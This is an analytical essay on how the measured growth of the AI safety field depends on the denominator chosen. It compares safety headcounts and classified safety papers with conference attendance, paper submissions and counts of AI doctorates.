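# Choosing a Denominator for the Size of the AI Field

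## What a safety share is and how safety work is counted

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or, in the strictest usage, a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Few people do this work compared with the number in the AI industry and academic field as a whole. The size of their share, and whether it is growing or shrinking, matters to funders, governments and people choosing a career, since many of them reason that an extra worker does more good in a neglected field than in a crowded one. Claims about this share nearly always divide some measure of safety work by some measure of all AI effort.

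The safety share can rise or fall for the same count of safety researchers, depending on how the size of the AI field is measured. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the number of people in technical safety research at about 600, up from his estimate of about 300 for 2022. The share therefore rose only if the AI field less than doubled over those three years. By some reasonable measures it did, and by others it more than doubled, so two people can report opposite trends without either making an arithmetic error.

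A comment under the 2025 post shows how easily the choice of denominator goes unnoticed. The commenter compared McAleese's growth rate for technical safety staff, 21% a year, with a guess of 30–40% a year for "capabilities" research (work that makes AI systems more powerful), and concluded that safety was growing a bit more slowly. As evidence, the commenter cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and a doubling in the yearly number of machine-learning papers roughly every two years. Those figures work out to 78% and 41% a year, so one of the commenter's two measures of AI grows nearly twice as fast as the other.

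### Shares, ratios and growth multiples

A safety share is a fraction whose numerator, the safety work, is part of its denominator, the total, with both measured in the same unit. Olson (2026) made a rough count of this kind in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. A reader can interpret this share without comparing it to other years.

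When the numerator and denominator have different units, the fraction is a safety ratio, such as safety researchers per billion dollars of AI investment. A safety ratio is useful only for tracking change over time, because its level means very little. Nobody knows whether five researchers per billion dollars is a lot, and the figure changes if investment is measured in euros.

Mixing stocks and flows can also distort a safety share. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of people AI companies employ. A flow is an amount per year, such as the number of doctorates universities award. A flow can change much faster than the stock it feeds. If a field of 1,000 people gains 100 newcomers one year and 200 the next, and nobody leaves, the flow doubles while the stock grows from 1,100 to 1,300. Dividing the stock of safety researchers by the flow of newcomers to AI would therefore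 make safety's share appear to fall sharply that year, even if the makeup of the workforce had hardly changed.

Safety headcounts usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work, so two people who each work 20 hours a week all year count as one FTE.

The growth multiple of any measure is its value in the last year divided by its value in the first. With that, the change in a share (or a ratio) reduces to one division:

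change in the share = growth multiple of the numerator ÷ growth multiple of the denominator

An invented country has 20 safety researchers among its 1,000 AI workers and $100 million of AI investment a year. Three years later, it has 40 safety researchers among 1,500 AI workers and $500 million of investment a year. The number of safety researchers has a growth multiple of 2 and the workforce has a growth multiple of 1.5, so the safety share is multiplied by 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33, rising by a third from 2% to 2.67%. Investment has a growth multiple of 5, so the safety ratio is multiplied by 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, falling by 60% from 0.2 researchers per million dollars to 0.08.

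The same division works on yearly rates. When safety staff grow 21% a year and the field grows 35%, the safety share is multiplied each year by 1.21 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.90, so it shrinks by about a tenth. A safety count that doubles in three years grows about 26% a year. That is its break-even rate, and the safety share rises against any denominator that grows more slowly.

The trend in the safety share depends only on the growth multiples of the safety headcount and the field, so a badly incomplete safety headcount can still give the right trend if it misses the same fraction of researchers each year. A count that misses half of all safety researchers in both years halves the share but leaves the trend exactly right. If the count misses half in the first year and only a third in the last, it overstates the growth multiple for safety researchers by a third.

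### What could go underneath

The usual candidates for the denominator are these:

- Conference attendance and submissions: how many people register for the big machine-learning conferences each year, and how many papers they send in.
- AI doctorates: how many people finish a PhD in the field each year.
- Employment: how many people hold jobs building AI systems at a given moment.
- Investment: how much money investors put into AI companies in a year.
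- Capital expenditure: how much companies spend in a year on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.
- Research budgets: how much companies and governments spend on AI research in a year.
- Training compute: how many arithmetic operations go into training a model.
- Installed compute: how much chip capacity is in place, often stated as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

Attendance, doctorates and jobs are all counts of people, so dividing a safety headcount by any of them can give something close to a true share. With money or compute as the denominator, the result is only a ratio unless someone also measures safety work in dollars or chips.

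Even a simple headcount requires deciding whom to include. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, said that more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities and about 100 on safety. McAleese mentioned the capabilities figure but gave a far lower one of his own, because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates people who build AI systems from those who use AI tools in other roles and from workers whose tasks AI merely touches. Moving the boundaries between these groups can enormously change the measured size of the "AI workforce" even when nobody is hired or fired.

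### McAleese's two headcounts

The numerator has boundary problems of its own, and McAleese's two counts show them best because he published his tables row by row. His first, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, 400 in all. It defines technical work as machine-learning research and conceptual research aimed directly at safety, and non-technical work as governance, policy and research about the field itself. The 2025 post counted about 600 technical FTEs and 500 non-technical ones, 1,100 in all. Based on these rounded figures, the technical count grew by a factor of 2.0, the non-technical count by 5.0 and the total by 2.75.

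For the 2025 count, he used Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research assistant, to list about 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. He then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and settled on a number that he called "an intuitive guess". He used a similar method in 2022, but also asked some people who worked at the organisations.

The plainest objection came from a staff member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, who argued that the count really covers people at AI safety organisations and that a lot of safety work happens in places without that label, above all in universities. Chinese groups were also largely missing. McAleese agreed. He gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides the week between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods (ways of making a model's goals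 match its developers' intentions). His figures would not include this researcher at all.

Individual rows are also unreliable, with possible errors in both directions. The same commenter put the Center's technical safety staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40, where he had 30. But an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge said that its 25 FTEs cover a broad range of ethics and humanities research, and that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks McAleese has in mind. Errors like these mostly cancel out in a total of several hundred.

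### Two lists built differently

Differences between the lists matter more when estimating a trend, because the error from a change in coverage does not cancel out across years.

The 2022 technical list has a row of 80 people under "Other", made up of independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. McAleese found them by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. They are more than a quarter of his 277 technical researchers, a total he rounded up to 300. The 2025 list has no such row. It gives a couple of lone researchers their own lines and counts 20 FTEs at the training programme MATS, but it leaves out most independents, which lowers measured growth. Without "Other", the 2022 total is 197, and the 2025 total of 604 active FTEs is about three times that.

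However, the 2025 list is much more thorough. It includes some 20 groups founded in 2022 or earlier that had no row of their own on the 2022 technical list, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, and the Constellation research centre, with 18. Together these groups account for about 150 of the 2025 FTEs. Some of their people may have been counted among the 80 "Others", but many look like growth only because McAleese had not noticed them before.

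The nineteen technical organisations on both lists are an odd sample. They had 192 researchers in 2022 and 215 in 2025, after three of them had closed. Anthropic grew from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 to 10, though its own staff member would dispute that drop. Most of the doubling therefore comes from organisations that were new or that McAleese had not counted before.

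The non-technical lists differ more. In 2022 he was counting researchers, and under pressure from commenters he cut several rows to people who did safety research in a narrow sense. He reduced the Leverhulme Centre from 10 to 4, and the Future of Life Institute, which does mostly policy and advocacy, to 4. The 2025 categories include advocacy and support for whistleblowers, and the list gives the Future of Life Institute 10 and the Leverhulme Centre 25, of whom its employee would count about six. Some of the growth is certainly real. Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation all opened in 2023 or 2024, and they account for 85 of the 489 non-technical FTEs. The number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on their Google Scholar profile also rose from 45 to more than 300. But the 2022 count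 was stricter than the 2025 one, so the fivefold rise between them overstates the field's growth. This also affects the total of 1,100, which includes the looser count.

### Projecting today's staff into the past

McAleese fitted the 21% growth rate to the 2025 list alone, so it avoids the mismatch between lists, but it has a different flaw. He needed each organisation's size in every year from 2010 to 2025 and had only its current size, so he assumed that each had had its present staff since the year it opened. He confirmed this when a reader asked why the figure for 2015 looked too high. The model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. It also gives more than 50 for the whole field in 2015, while the reader, who was around then, would have guessed at most 30.

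This flattens growth. In the 2025 table, the organisations that existed in 2022 have 386 technical FTEs in total, and those active in 2025 have 604. That is a growth multiple of 1.6, compared with 2.0 in the headline. The whole increase comes from organisations that opened from 2023 on, less the 25 people at three that closed. Anthropic adds nothing to the increase because the model uses a figure of 40 safety researchers for it from 2021 onwards, although the 2022 post put the number at 15. The non-technical totals are 294 and 489, a multiple of 1.7.

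In 2022 McAleese used a different rule, which assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero at its founding to its current size. That produced a fitted growth rate of 28% a year. Applied to the 2025 list, with each organisation starting at one person, the rule gives a 2022 technical total of only about 160 and a growth multiple of nearly 4. It errs in the opposite direction, understating past headcounts, because some groups reach full size quickly and stay there. For example, the rule gives Conjecture, a London company that opened in 2022, one researcher that year, but McAleese counted 10 at the time.

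The table lists these readings of technical headcount. The last column gives the yearly growth rate each denominator would need for the safety share to stay constant.

| Basis of the 2022 figure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth multiple | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, present size since founding | 386 | 604 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Headline figures | 300 | 600 | 2.0 | 26% |
| 2022 list before rounding | 277 | 604 | 2.2 | 30% |
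| 2022 list without "Other" | 197 | 604 | 3.1 | 45% |
| 2025 list, straight-line growth from one person | about 160 | 604 | 3.8 | 56% |

Both extremes rest on a rule that is plainly false for many organisations, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. For technical staff, 2.0 is a fair working figure, though it could easily be 2.5. If the denominator grew 20% or 80% a year, it is clear over most of this range whether the safety fraction rose or fell. If it grew 35% a year, the middle of the commenter's guess for capabilities research, the safety fraction fell on the headline figures but rose if the "Other" row is removed from the 2022 list.

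McAleese gave ranges for the 2022 figures of 99 to 558 technical researchers and 41 to 203 non-technical ones. He added up the lowest guesses for every row to get the bottom of each range and the highest guesses to get the top. The ranges are wider than they need to be because he treated every guess as wrong in the same direction. He gave no ranges for the 2025 figures.

### Rival counts

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Benjamin Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, also estimates 400 FTEs for 2022, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. This is only weak confirmation of McAleese's total, because Hilton took a geometric mean of three estimates, one of which was McAleese's list with minor changes. For technical safety, the estimate was 196 from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, 267 from McAleese's list, and 580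 from a method that also estimated how much academic work, in computer science and beyond, bears on the problem. Counting people outside the dedicated organisations therefore roughly doubles the field, though the exact figure is unreliable, with an interval from 125 to 1,848.

Hilton also differs from McAleese in leaving out people who were still building up their skills; McAleese's "Other" row included students and programme participants. When 80,000 Hours raised its published figure from 300 to 400 in December 2022, Hilton explained that the estimate had improved and the number of researchers had not notably changed. Much of the apparent growth across published estimates (50 in 2020, under 100 in 2021, 300 or 400 in 2022) comes from successive authors searching more thoroughly.

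The 2025 figures have had a similar reception. One LessWrong reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always go up (the new list has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, the old one fewer than 50) and inferred that he was probably undercounting the present by 50–100%. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* also calls the 1,100 a possible undercount, because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Olson's count for March 2026 also suggests an undercount. She found 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, while McAleese's two lists have about 105 at the first three together and none at xAI. For OpenAI alone, she counted roughly 200 and he has 25. Mentat complains that the column does not define safety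 work, and differing definitions could explain much of the gap, since a company would count a team that filters harmful requests from a chatbot as safety staff and McAleese often would not.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) shows how broad a definition of safety can be. It counts publications on explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness to hostile inputs, as well as on the alignment problems that concern McAleese. Its searches found more than 3,000 papers with "machine learning" as a keyword in a period ending in 2019, when the groups on McAleese's lists were still a tiny community. The journal with the largest number of technical papers in the count was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which few people at those groups would think of as a safety journal.

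None of these other estimates can replace McAleese's figures for measuring change. Olson's covers only one date, as does the "few thousand" from 80,000 Hours, and no comparable recount for 2026 seems to exist. The closest figure to a wide count for an earlier year is the 580 in Hilton's calculation. Comparing it with "a few thousand" would suggest faster growth than McAleese found, but the two figures come from different methods and cover different sets of risks. If safety work in ordinary university departments and product teams has grown faster than the dedicated organisations, a doubling understates the numerator's growth, but nobody has yet counted those people at two dates using the same method.

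## Counting the research community by conference attendance and submissions

The wider AI field has a better record, since the organisers of the largest machine-learning conference, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), have published its attendance for every year since 2010. Researchers from universities and companies have met there each year since 1987 to present new work. According to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet, 1,354 people registered in 2010, 3,852 in 2015, 13,000 in 2019 and about 26,382 in 2025.

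This series makes a good denominator because it is public, one body compiles it, it covers sixteen years, and it counts roughly the right people. Most people who go to NeurIPS can train and test machine-learning models, so they could take up technical safety research without much retraining. A funder who asks how neglected safety is mostly wants to know how many of the people who could do this work are doing it. Investment figures don't show this, since they include the cost of sales teams and data centres. Plenty of researchers never attend NeurIPS, but the trend is right if the same fraction of researchers attends each year.

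Conference registrations grew by a factor of 19.5 between 2010 and 2025, or 22% a year, close to the 21% that McAleese fitted for technical safety staff. Between 2022 and 2025 they grew by a factor of 1.7, or 20% a year. A safety headcount that doubles in three years grows 26% a year, so by this measure safety grew faster than the field.

The fraction of researchers who attend has changed, especially since 2020. The table compares NeurIPS with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the conference most similar to it. The ICML figures up to 2024 come from the ICML (2024) fact sheet, and the 2025 figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics.

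| Year | NeurIPS registrations | ICML attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8,008 | 2,429 |
| 2018 | 8,648 | 5,019 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 6,483 |
| 2020 (both online) | 22,823 | 10,806 |
| 2021 (both online) | 17,091 | 8,863 |
| 2022 | 15,390 | 7,103 |
| 2023 | 16,382 | 7,921 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 9,095 |
| 2025 | about 26,382 | 8,000 |

### Online tickets, full venues and long flights

NeurIPS registrations jumped 76% in 2020, when the pandemic moved the conference online, and then fell by a third over the next two years. The number of machine learning researchers did not fall by a third in that time. Online attendance was cheap and required no travel or visa, which let many people register who would never have attended in person. Registrations in 2025 were therefore 2.0 times the 2019 level but only 1.2 times the 2020 level.

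Attendance totals since 2022 combine in-person and virtual attendees, which makes them less reliable than they look. ICML publishes the split for two of those years, 2022 and 2023. Its total attendance rose 12% between them, while in-person attendance rose 40%, from 4,893 to 6,872, and virtual attendance halved.

The NeurIPS fact sheet separates virtual from in-person registrations only for 2025, when 2,366 people registered for the virtual conference. If 31% of its 2022 registrants were virtual, as at ICML that year, then in-person attendance grew 2.3-fold, from about 10,600 to about 24,000. A safety headcount that doubled over the same period would have grown faster than total registrations but more slowly than in-person attendance. Total registrations are probably the better measure of the field's growth, because someone who attended virtually in 2022 and in person in 2025 was in the field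 both years.

(The 2025 figures don't quite add up. The fact sheet has about 24,500 people in San Diego and 463 at a second site in Mexico City, which together with the virtual registrants makes nearly 950 more than the stated total. An error of 4% hardly affects the trend.)

Conference attendance also depends on the venue. NeurIPS attendance grew 53% in 2017, 8% in 2018 and 50% in 2019, while ICML attendance grew 107% in 2018. The two 2018 figures can't both reflect the growth of a single research community. ICML had moved from Sydney to Stockholm, a much shorter trip for most researchers, and NeurIPS had probably run out of room in Montreal. Attendance at a sold-out conference reflects only the venue's capacity.

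The 2026 attendance figure will be hard to interpret because NeurIPS will be split across three cities. The NeurIPS (2026) newsletter announced a main conference in Sydney with satellites in Atlanta and Paris, all between 6 and 13 December. The Mexico City site was too small to affect the 2025 total much, but three large sites could change attendance in either direction. A researcher in Lyon who would never fly to Sydney can take a train to Paris, and an American who always attends might skip a year. The NeurIPS (2026) workshop announcement already reflects the change in venues. The organisers accepted 102 workshops, up from 63 in 2025, and explained that acceptance rates differed between the cities partly because of the number of rooms.

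### Adding up the other conferences

Pooling many conferences can dampen these swings. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reports a total 2025 attendance of 101,120 across the major AI conferences it tracks. NeurIPS accounts for more than a quarter of this, followed by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with 11,040 and the computer-vision conference CVPR with 9,380.

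Estimates of the field's growth depend heavily on which conference is used. Between 2022 and 2025 NeurIPS grew 71% and ICML only 13%. This gap more likely reflects people who can afford only one trip a year increasingly choosing NeurIPS than slow growth in the field, so using ICML as the denominator would probably overstate how fast safety has grown relative to the field.

Pooling solves that problem but creates others. Someone who attends three conferences is counted three times. ICCV, another computer-vision conference, drew 7,730 people in 2025 but meets only in odd-numbered years, so it raises the total every other year regardless of whether the field has grown. The list of conferences is also slightly unclear. The text of the report names sixteen, but the 2025 total adds up only with a seventeenth, the computational-linguistics conference ACL. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at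 major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), which republishes the series, also warns that online and hybrid formats make comparisons over time less straightforward.

### Aschenbrenner's 300 to 1

The best-known use of conference attendance as a denominator is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), where he argued that far fewer people worked on alignment than outsiders assumed. He estimated that there were "plausibly 100,000 ML capabilities researchers in the world (30,000 attended ICML alone)" and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 300 to 1. He dated the attendance figure to ICML 2021.

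ICML 2021 took place online, and ICML counted 8,863 attendees, less than a third of the 30,000 in the essay. Aschenbrenner probably took his number from an earlier edition of the AI Index, whose ICML series has a large spike in 2021. Stanford HAI attributes the spike to the virtual format, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ICML was also online in 2020 and its own figures show more people that year. The 30,000 is either a mistake or a count of something other than registered attendees.

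The error weakens his argument but doesn't refute it. He used the ICML figure to make 100,000 sound plausible, not to calculate it. If ICML drew 30% of the field, 8,863 attendees would imply about 30,000 researchers and a ratio of about 100 to 1. But nobody knows what fraction of the field attends ICML, and Todd had estimated more than 100,000 the year before.

I would worry more about the mismatch between the two counts. In the longer version of the claim, Aschenbrenner gives 100,000 as the number of people "working on ML/AI in total", then calls them capabilities researchers in the next sentence. The 300 are full-time technical safety researchers, a figure he took from "a recent post" (almost certainly McAleese's). He therefore compared a narrow count of safety researchers with the widest possible count of everyone else, which raises the ratio. His figures for individual companies are more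 comparable. He put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about 7 people in a company of about 400, and Anthropic's alignment and interpretability staff at perhaps 20–30 out of somewhat over 100.

### Submissions

Conferences also publish submission counts, which virtual tickets and venue capacity don't distort. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 valid submissions in 2025. The number grew 2.3-fold, or 18% a year.

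The chairs gave figures for only those two years, but submissions in other years can be estimated from accepted papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts the main-track papers that NeurIPS accepted each year. The conference accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025, a rate the chairs called on par with previous years. Dividing each year's count by 24.5% gives the estimates below.

| Year | Accepted papers | Main-track submissions |
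|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,898 | 9,467 |
| 2021 | 2,334 | about 9,500 (estimate) |
| 2022 | 2,671 | about 10,900 (estimate) |
| 2023 | 3,218 | about 13,100 (estimate) |
| 2024 | 4,034 | about 16,500 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 5,286 | 21,575 |

The estimates are rough because the acceptance rate varies, and it was only 20% in 2020. FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*, a trade-press article, mentions more than 15,000 submissions for 2024, so the estimate for that year may be a little high. Still, submissions seem to have roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while registrations grew by a factor of 1.7.

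The gap between growth in submissions and growth in registrations is wider over a longer period. *Submission Tsunami at NeurIPS 2025*, an unsigned forum post and so a weak source, gives 3,240 submissions for 2017. If that is right, submissions have since grown 6.7-fold and registrations 3.3-fold, so there are now twice as many submissions per registrant.

No main-track figure for NeurIPS 2026 seems to be public, but submissions to other conferences kept rising. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions, up 24% from 2025. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 valid submissions, 45% more than the 3,703 acceptances that Silva counted for 2025.

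### Why papers multiply faster than people

The ICLR count also depends heavily on what counts as a submission. Of the 19,525 papers submitted, authors withdrew 5,042, the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking the rules, and 13,763 received a decision. Comparing all submissions in one year with only the decided papers in another would create or hide growth of about 40%.

Separate tracks cause a similar problem. The NeurIPS submission figures cover only the main track, while datasets and position papers have their own tracks and committees. In 2026 the conference will also feature 88 papers already accepted by journals, according to the NeurIPS (2026) journal-track announcement. If authors move between the main track and another, the main-track count changes even though the amount of research stays the same.

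Resubmission inflates the count too. If authors resubmitted each paper until a conference accepted it, and every attempt had a 25% chance, the average paper would be submitted 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 times. If conferences became stricter and the chance fell to 20%, the average would rise to 5, and total submissions would grow by a quarter with no extra research. Not every author is that persistent, but many rejected papers are resubmitted.

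Submissions also become a worse guide to the number of researchers when each researcher writes more papers. AI writing tools make this much easier, and they spread in exactly the years for which the safety trend is in dispute. The organisers of the NeurIPS position-paper track required papers to be substantially human-written for 2026, and the post announcing the rule called the use of AI to write papers "an acute risk for the peer review system" (NeurIPS, 2026). Nobody has measured how much of the growth in submissions comes from these tools.

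Submissions to the big conferences aren't a good guide to total research output. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of about 9% a year. In 2024 the total grew only 6.3%, while NeurIPS accepted 25% more papers than the year before. A LessWrong commenter claimed that machine-learning papers were doubling every two years, which is faster than the growth in either HAI's count or NeurIPS acceptances.

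### Safety papers over all papers

Even a perfect submission count would be the wrong denominator for a safety headcount. Suppose a field has 100 safety researchers and 900 others, who each write one paper a year, and a new writing tool doubles everyone's output. The number of safety researchers per thousand submissions falls from 100 to 50, although the field still has the same people. Safety papers stay at 10% of all papers, because the tool affects the numerator and the denominator equally. Submissions should therefore be the denominator for safety papers, which gives a true share.

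In practice the count has to use accepted papers, because conferences don't publish how many of their submissions are about safety. The two shares are related as follows:

safety share of accepted papers = safety share of submissions × (acceptance rate of safety papers ÷ acceptance rate of all papers)

If reviewers have warmed to safety work since 2020, the share of accepted papers will have risen faster than the share of submissions.

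Silva classified 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 from four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva uses the yearly count to argue that safety research rarely deals with racial harm.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A second pass with a longer prompt scored how central safety was to each paper and removed those where it was minor, reducing 3,172 candidates to 2,182 safety papers.

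| Year | Accepted papers, ten venues | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

(The figure for 2021 and 2022 is what remains after subtracting the other years from the total.)

Silva checked the labels by running a sample through a second model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first pass 98% of the time, but on whether the concern was central only 85% of the time. One author then labelled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 96. So a fair number of borderline papers are probably in the wrong class. Scattered errors like these affect the exact share, but they are unlikely to produce a fourfold rise between 2023 and 2025.

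Safety papers increased much more than any of the headcounts did. Even if all 126 papers from 2021 and 2022 had appeared in 2022, the number of safety papers would have grown tenfold by 2025 and their share more than fourfold. McAleese's technical headcount doubled over the same three years.

Some of the difference must come from university researchers who belong to no organisation on his lists. Some also comes from the spread of language models, since the definition requires "highly capable systems" and there were few to write about in 2020. Making language models follow instructions has since become an ordinary part of building products, and a paper about it can now count as alignment research.

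The growth also depends on how strict the definition is. Silva reports that the looser first-pass series ran about 1.5–2 percentage points above the final one. If the gap was that wide in 2020 as well, the first-pass share rose three- to fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%, compared with thirteenfold for the final series.

A still stricter definition would include only the topics closest to the catastrophes that motivate much of the field: control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk. Together these account for 28 of the 2,182 papers over six years, too few to show a trend. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72%.

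## Counting trained people: AI doctorates and industry employment

The number of papers or conference tickets is only a proxy for the number of researchers. University reports of doctorates awarded and LinkedIn's figures on how many of its members work with AI are more direct counts of people.

The case for using doctorates is that a PhD is training in research, so the number awarded tracks the supply of people who could work on alignment if someone paid them to. The degree also has a fairly stable meaning, because universities award it and people don't simply report it on an online profile. The case for using employment is that it shows where people work and includes engineers who never did a PhD and students who left without finishing one. It is also a stock, like the safety headcount.

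### The Taulbee Survey

The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey is the main source on computing doctorates in North America. It asks departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information science about their students, degrees and staff. Participation is voluntary, and 141 of the 226 departments and schools invited (62%) took part, according to the *Taulbee Survey 2025*.

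The departments and schools that answered the survey awarded 1,909 computer science doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year. To measure trends, the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* chapter uses only the 63 that reported their figures every year from 2020 to 2025. This group awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020, 1,164 in 2024 and 1,351 in 2025, a rise of 50.6% in five years and 16.1% in the last year. The five-year rise averages 8.5% a year, far below the 26% a year that would match a safety headcount doubling every three years.

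The fixed group is new. Until the 2025 edition, the Computing Research Association reported trends by adding up whoever answered each year, so the total changed when departments joined or dropped out. The effect could be large. Sixteen fewer departments and schools answered in 2025 than in 2024, and the average one awarded 20 computer science doctorates. Losing 16 of average size would take 320 doctorates off the total, far more than the 187 that the fixed group gained that year. (The response rate rose from 50% to 62% over the same period, but only because the association invited 226 departments and schools instead of 314.)

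A fixed group of departments can't include new programmes, and this one has relatively few small departments. Units with 25 or fewer academic staff make up 6% of it but 16% of all respondents. Leaving out new programmes probably matters little for doctorates, since a new programme takes years to produce its first graduates. Leaving out new organisations would matter much more for a count of the safety field. The nineteen technical organisations on both of McAleese's lists grew by only 12% between 2022 and 2025, while his headline count doubled. Dividing that headline count by a count from a fixed group of departments compares a total that includes newcomers with one that excludes them.

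### How many of them do AI

Most computing doctorates aren't in AI, so the number of AI doctorates is a better denominator. Taulbee respondents also report each graduate's specialty. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, 10.2% of new computer science PhDs from American universities specialised in AI in 2010, 14.9% in 2020 and 19.1% in 2021. Inside Higher Ed (2024) reported 28% for AI and machine learning in 2022–23. AI still had the largest share of any specialty in 2025.

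Multiplying these shares by the national number of computer science doctorates gives a rough count of AI doctorates.

| Academic year ending | AI share | US computer science doctorates | Implied AI doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14.9% | 2,363 | about 350 |
| 2021 | 19.1% | 2,360 | about 450 |
| 2023 | 28% | 2,540 | about 710 |

On these figures, AI doctorates doubled in three years. McAleese's technical headcount also doubled in three years, though his period began in 2022. The safety share would therefore rise steeply as a proportion of all computing doctorates but stay roughly flat as a proportion of AI doctorates.

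The doubling is uncertain. The 28% covers computer engineering and information science as well as computer science. Those fields may have fewer AI specialists, in which case the AI share within computer science was above 28% and growth was faster. The shares also date from before the fixed group, so some of the change may come from a change in which departments answered.

Some of the rise in the AI share may also come from a change in how graduates label their work. The share rose by more than four percentage points between 2020 and 2021, while the total number of doctorates stayed the same. Those graduates had started years earlier, when fewer of them had reason to call their subject machine learning. The survey lists robotics and computer vision as a separate specialty, so a student who trains neural networks to recognise pedestrians could reasonably be counted under either.

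### 33 doctorates or 4,854

Sternlicht (2025), in the *Fortune* article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reported a much larger number of 4,854 people who earned "AI-relevant" doctorates in mathematics and computer science from American universities in 2022, up about 20% since 2014.

The same number, 4,854, appears in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by historical major field of doctorate and citizenship status* as the total for all mathematics and computer science. It combines 2,606 doctorates in computer and information sciences with 2,248 in mathematics and statistics, so it includes fields such as number theory. The 2014 total was 3,862, which makes the increase 26% rather than 20%. The survey behind the series changed its field codes in 2021, so figures from before and after the change are not fully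 comparable.

The *AI Talent Report* (2025), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, gives a reason for using a wide definition. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "Artificial intelligence" in 2022, but the council argued that many of the 1,484 people with doctorates labelled "Computer science" could also build AI systems, as could thousands of others in fields like mathematics. It classed 154 of the 2,320 fields in the federal education database as AI-relevant, including chemical engineering, presumably because chip factories employ chemical engineers.

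At the other extreme, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists just 33 doctorates from programmes officially coded as AI in 2023, 28 of them from Carnegie Mellon University. The count comes from the same federal database as the council's 205 for 2022, and the sixfold gap has no obvious explanation. Both figures are nearly useless as denominators because most people who write a thesis on machine learning do so in an ordinary computer science department.

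The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) defines computing broadly to include business analytics, medical informatics and digital arts. It reports more than 3,900 doctorates in 2023, up 52% from about 2,500 in 2013.

| What counts | Source | Year | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes coded as AI | AI Index | 2023 | 33 |
| Field labelled "Artificial intelligence" | Council of Economic Advisers | 2022 | 205 |
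| Field labelled "Computer science" | Council of Economic Advisers | 2022 | 1,484 |
| Computer and information sciences | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | 2022 | 2,606 |
| Computing, broadly defined | National Academies | 2023 | more than 3,900 |
| All mathematics and computer science | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | 2022 | 4,854 |

Two definitions can also give nearly the same total but include different people. CSET's *Leading the Charge* treats electrical engineering as an AI-related field. Replacing the mathematicians in the 4,854 with that year's 2,193 electrical engineers gives 4,799, but almost half the people are different.

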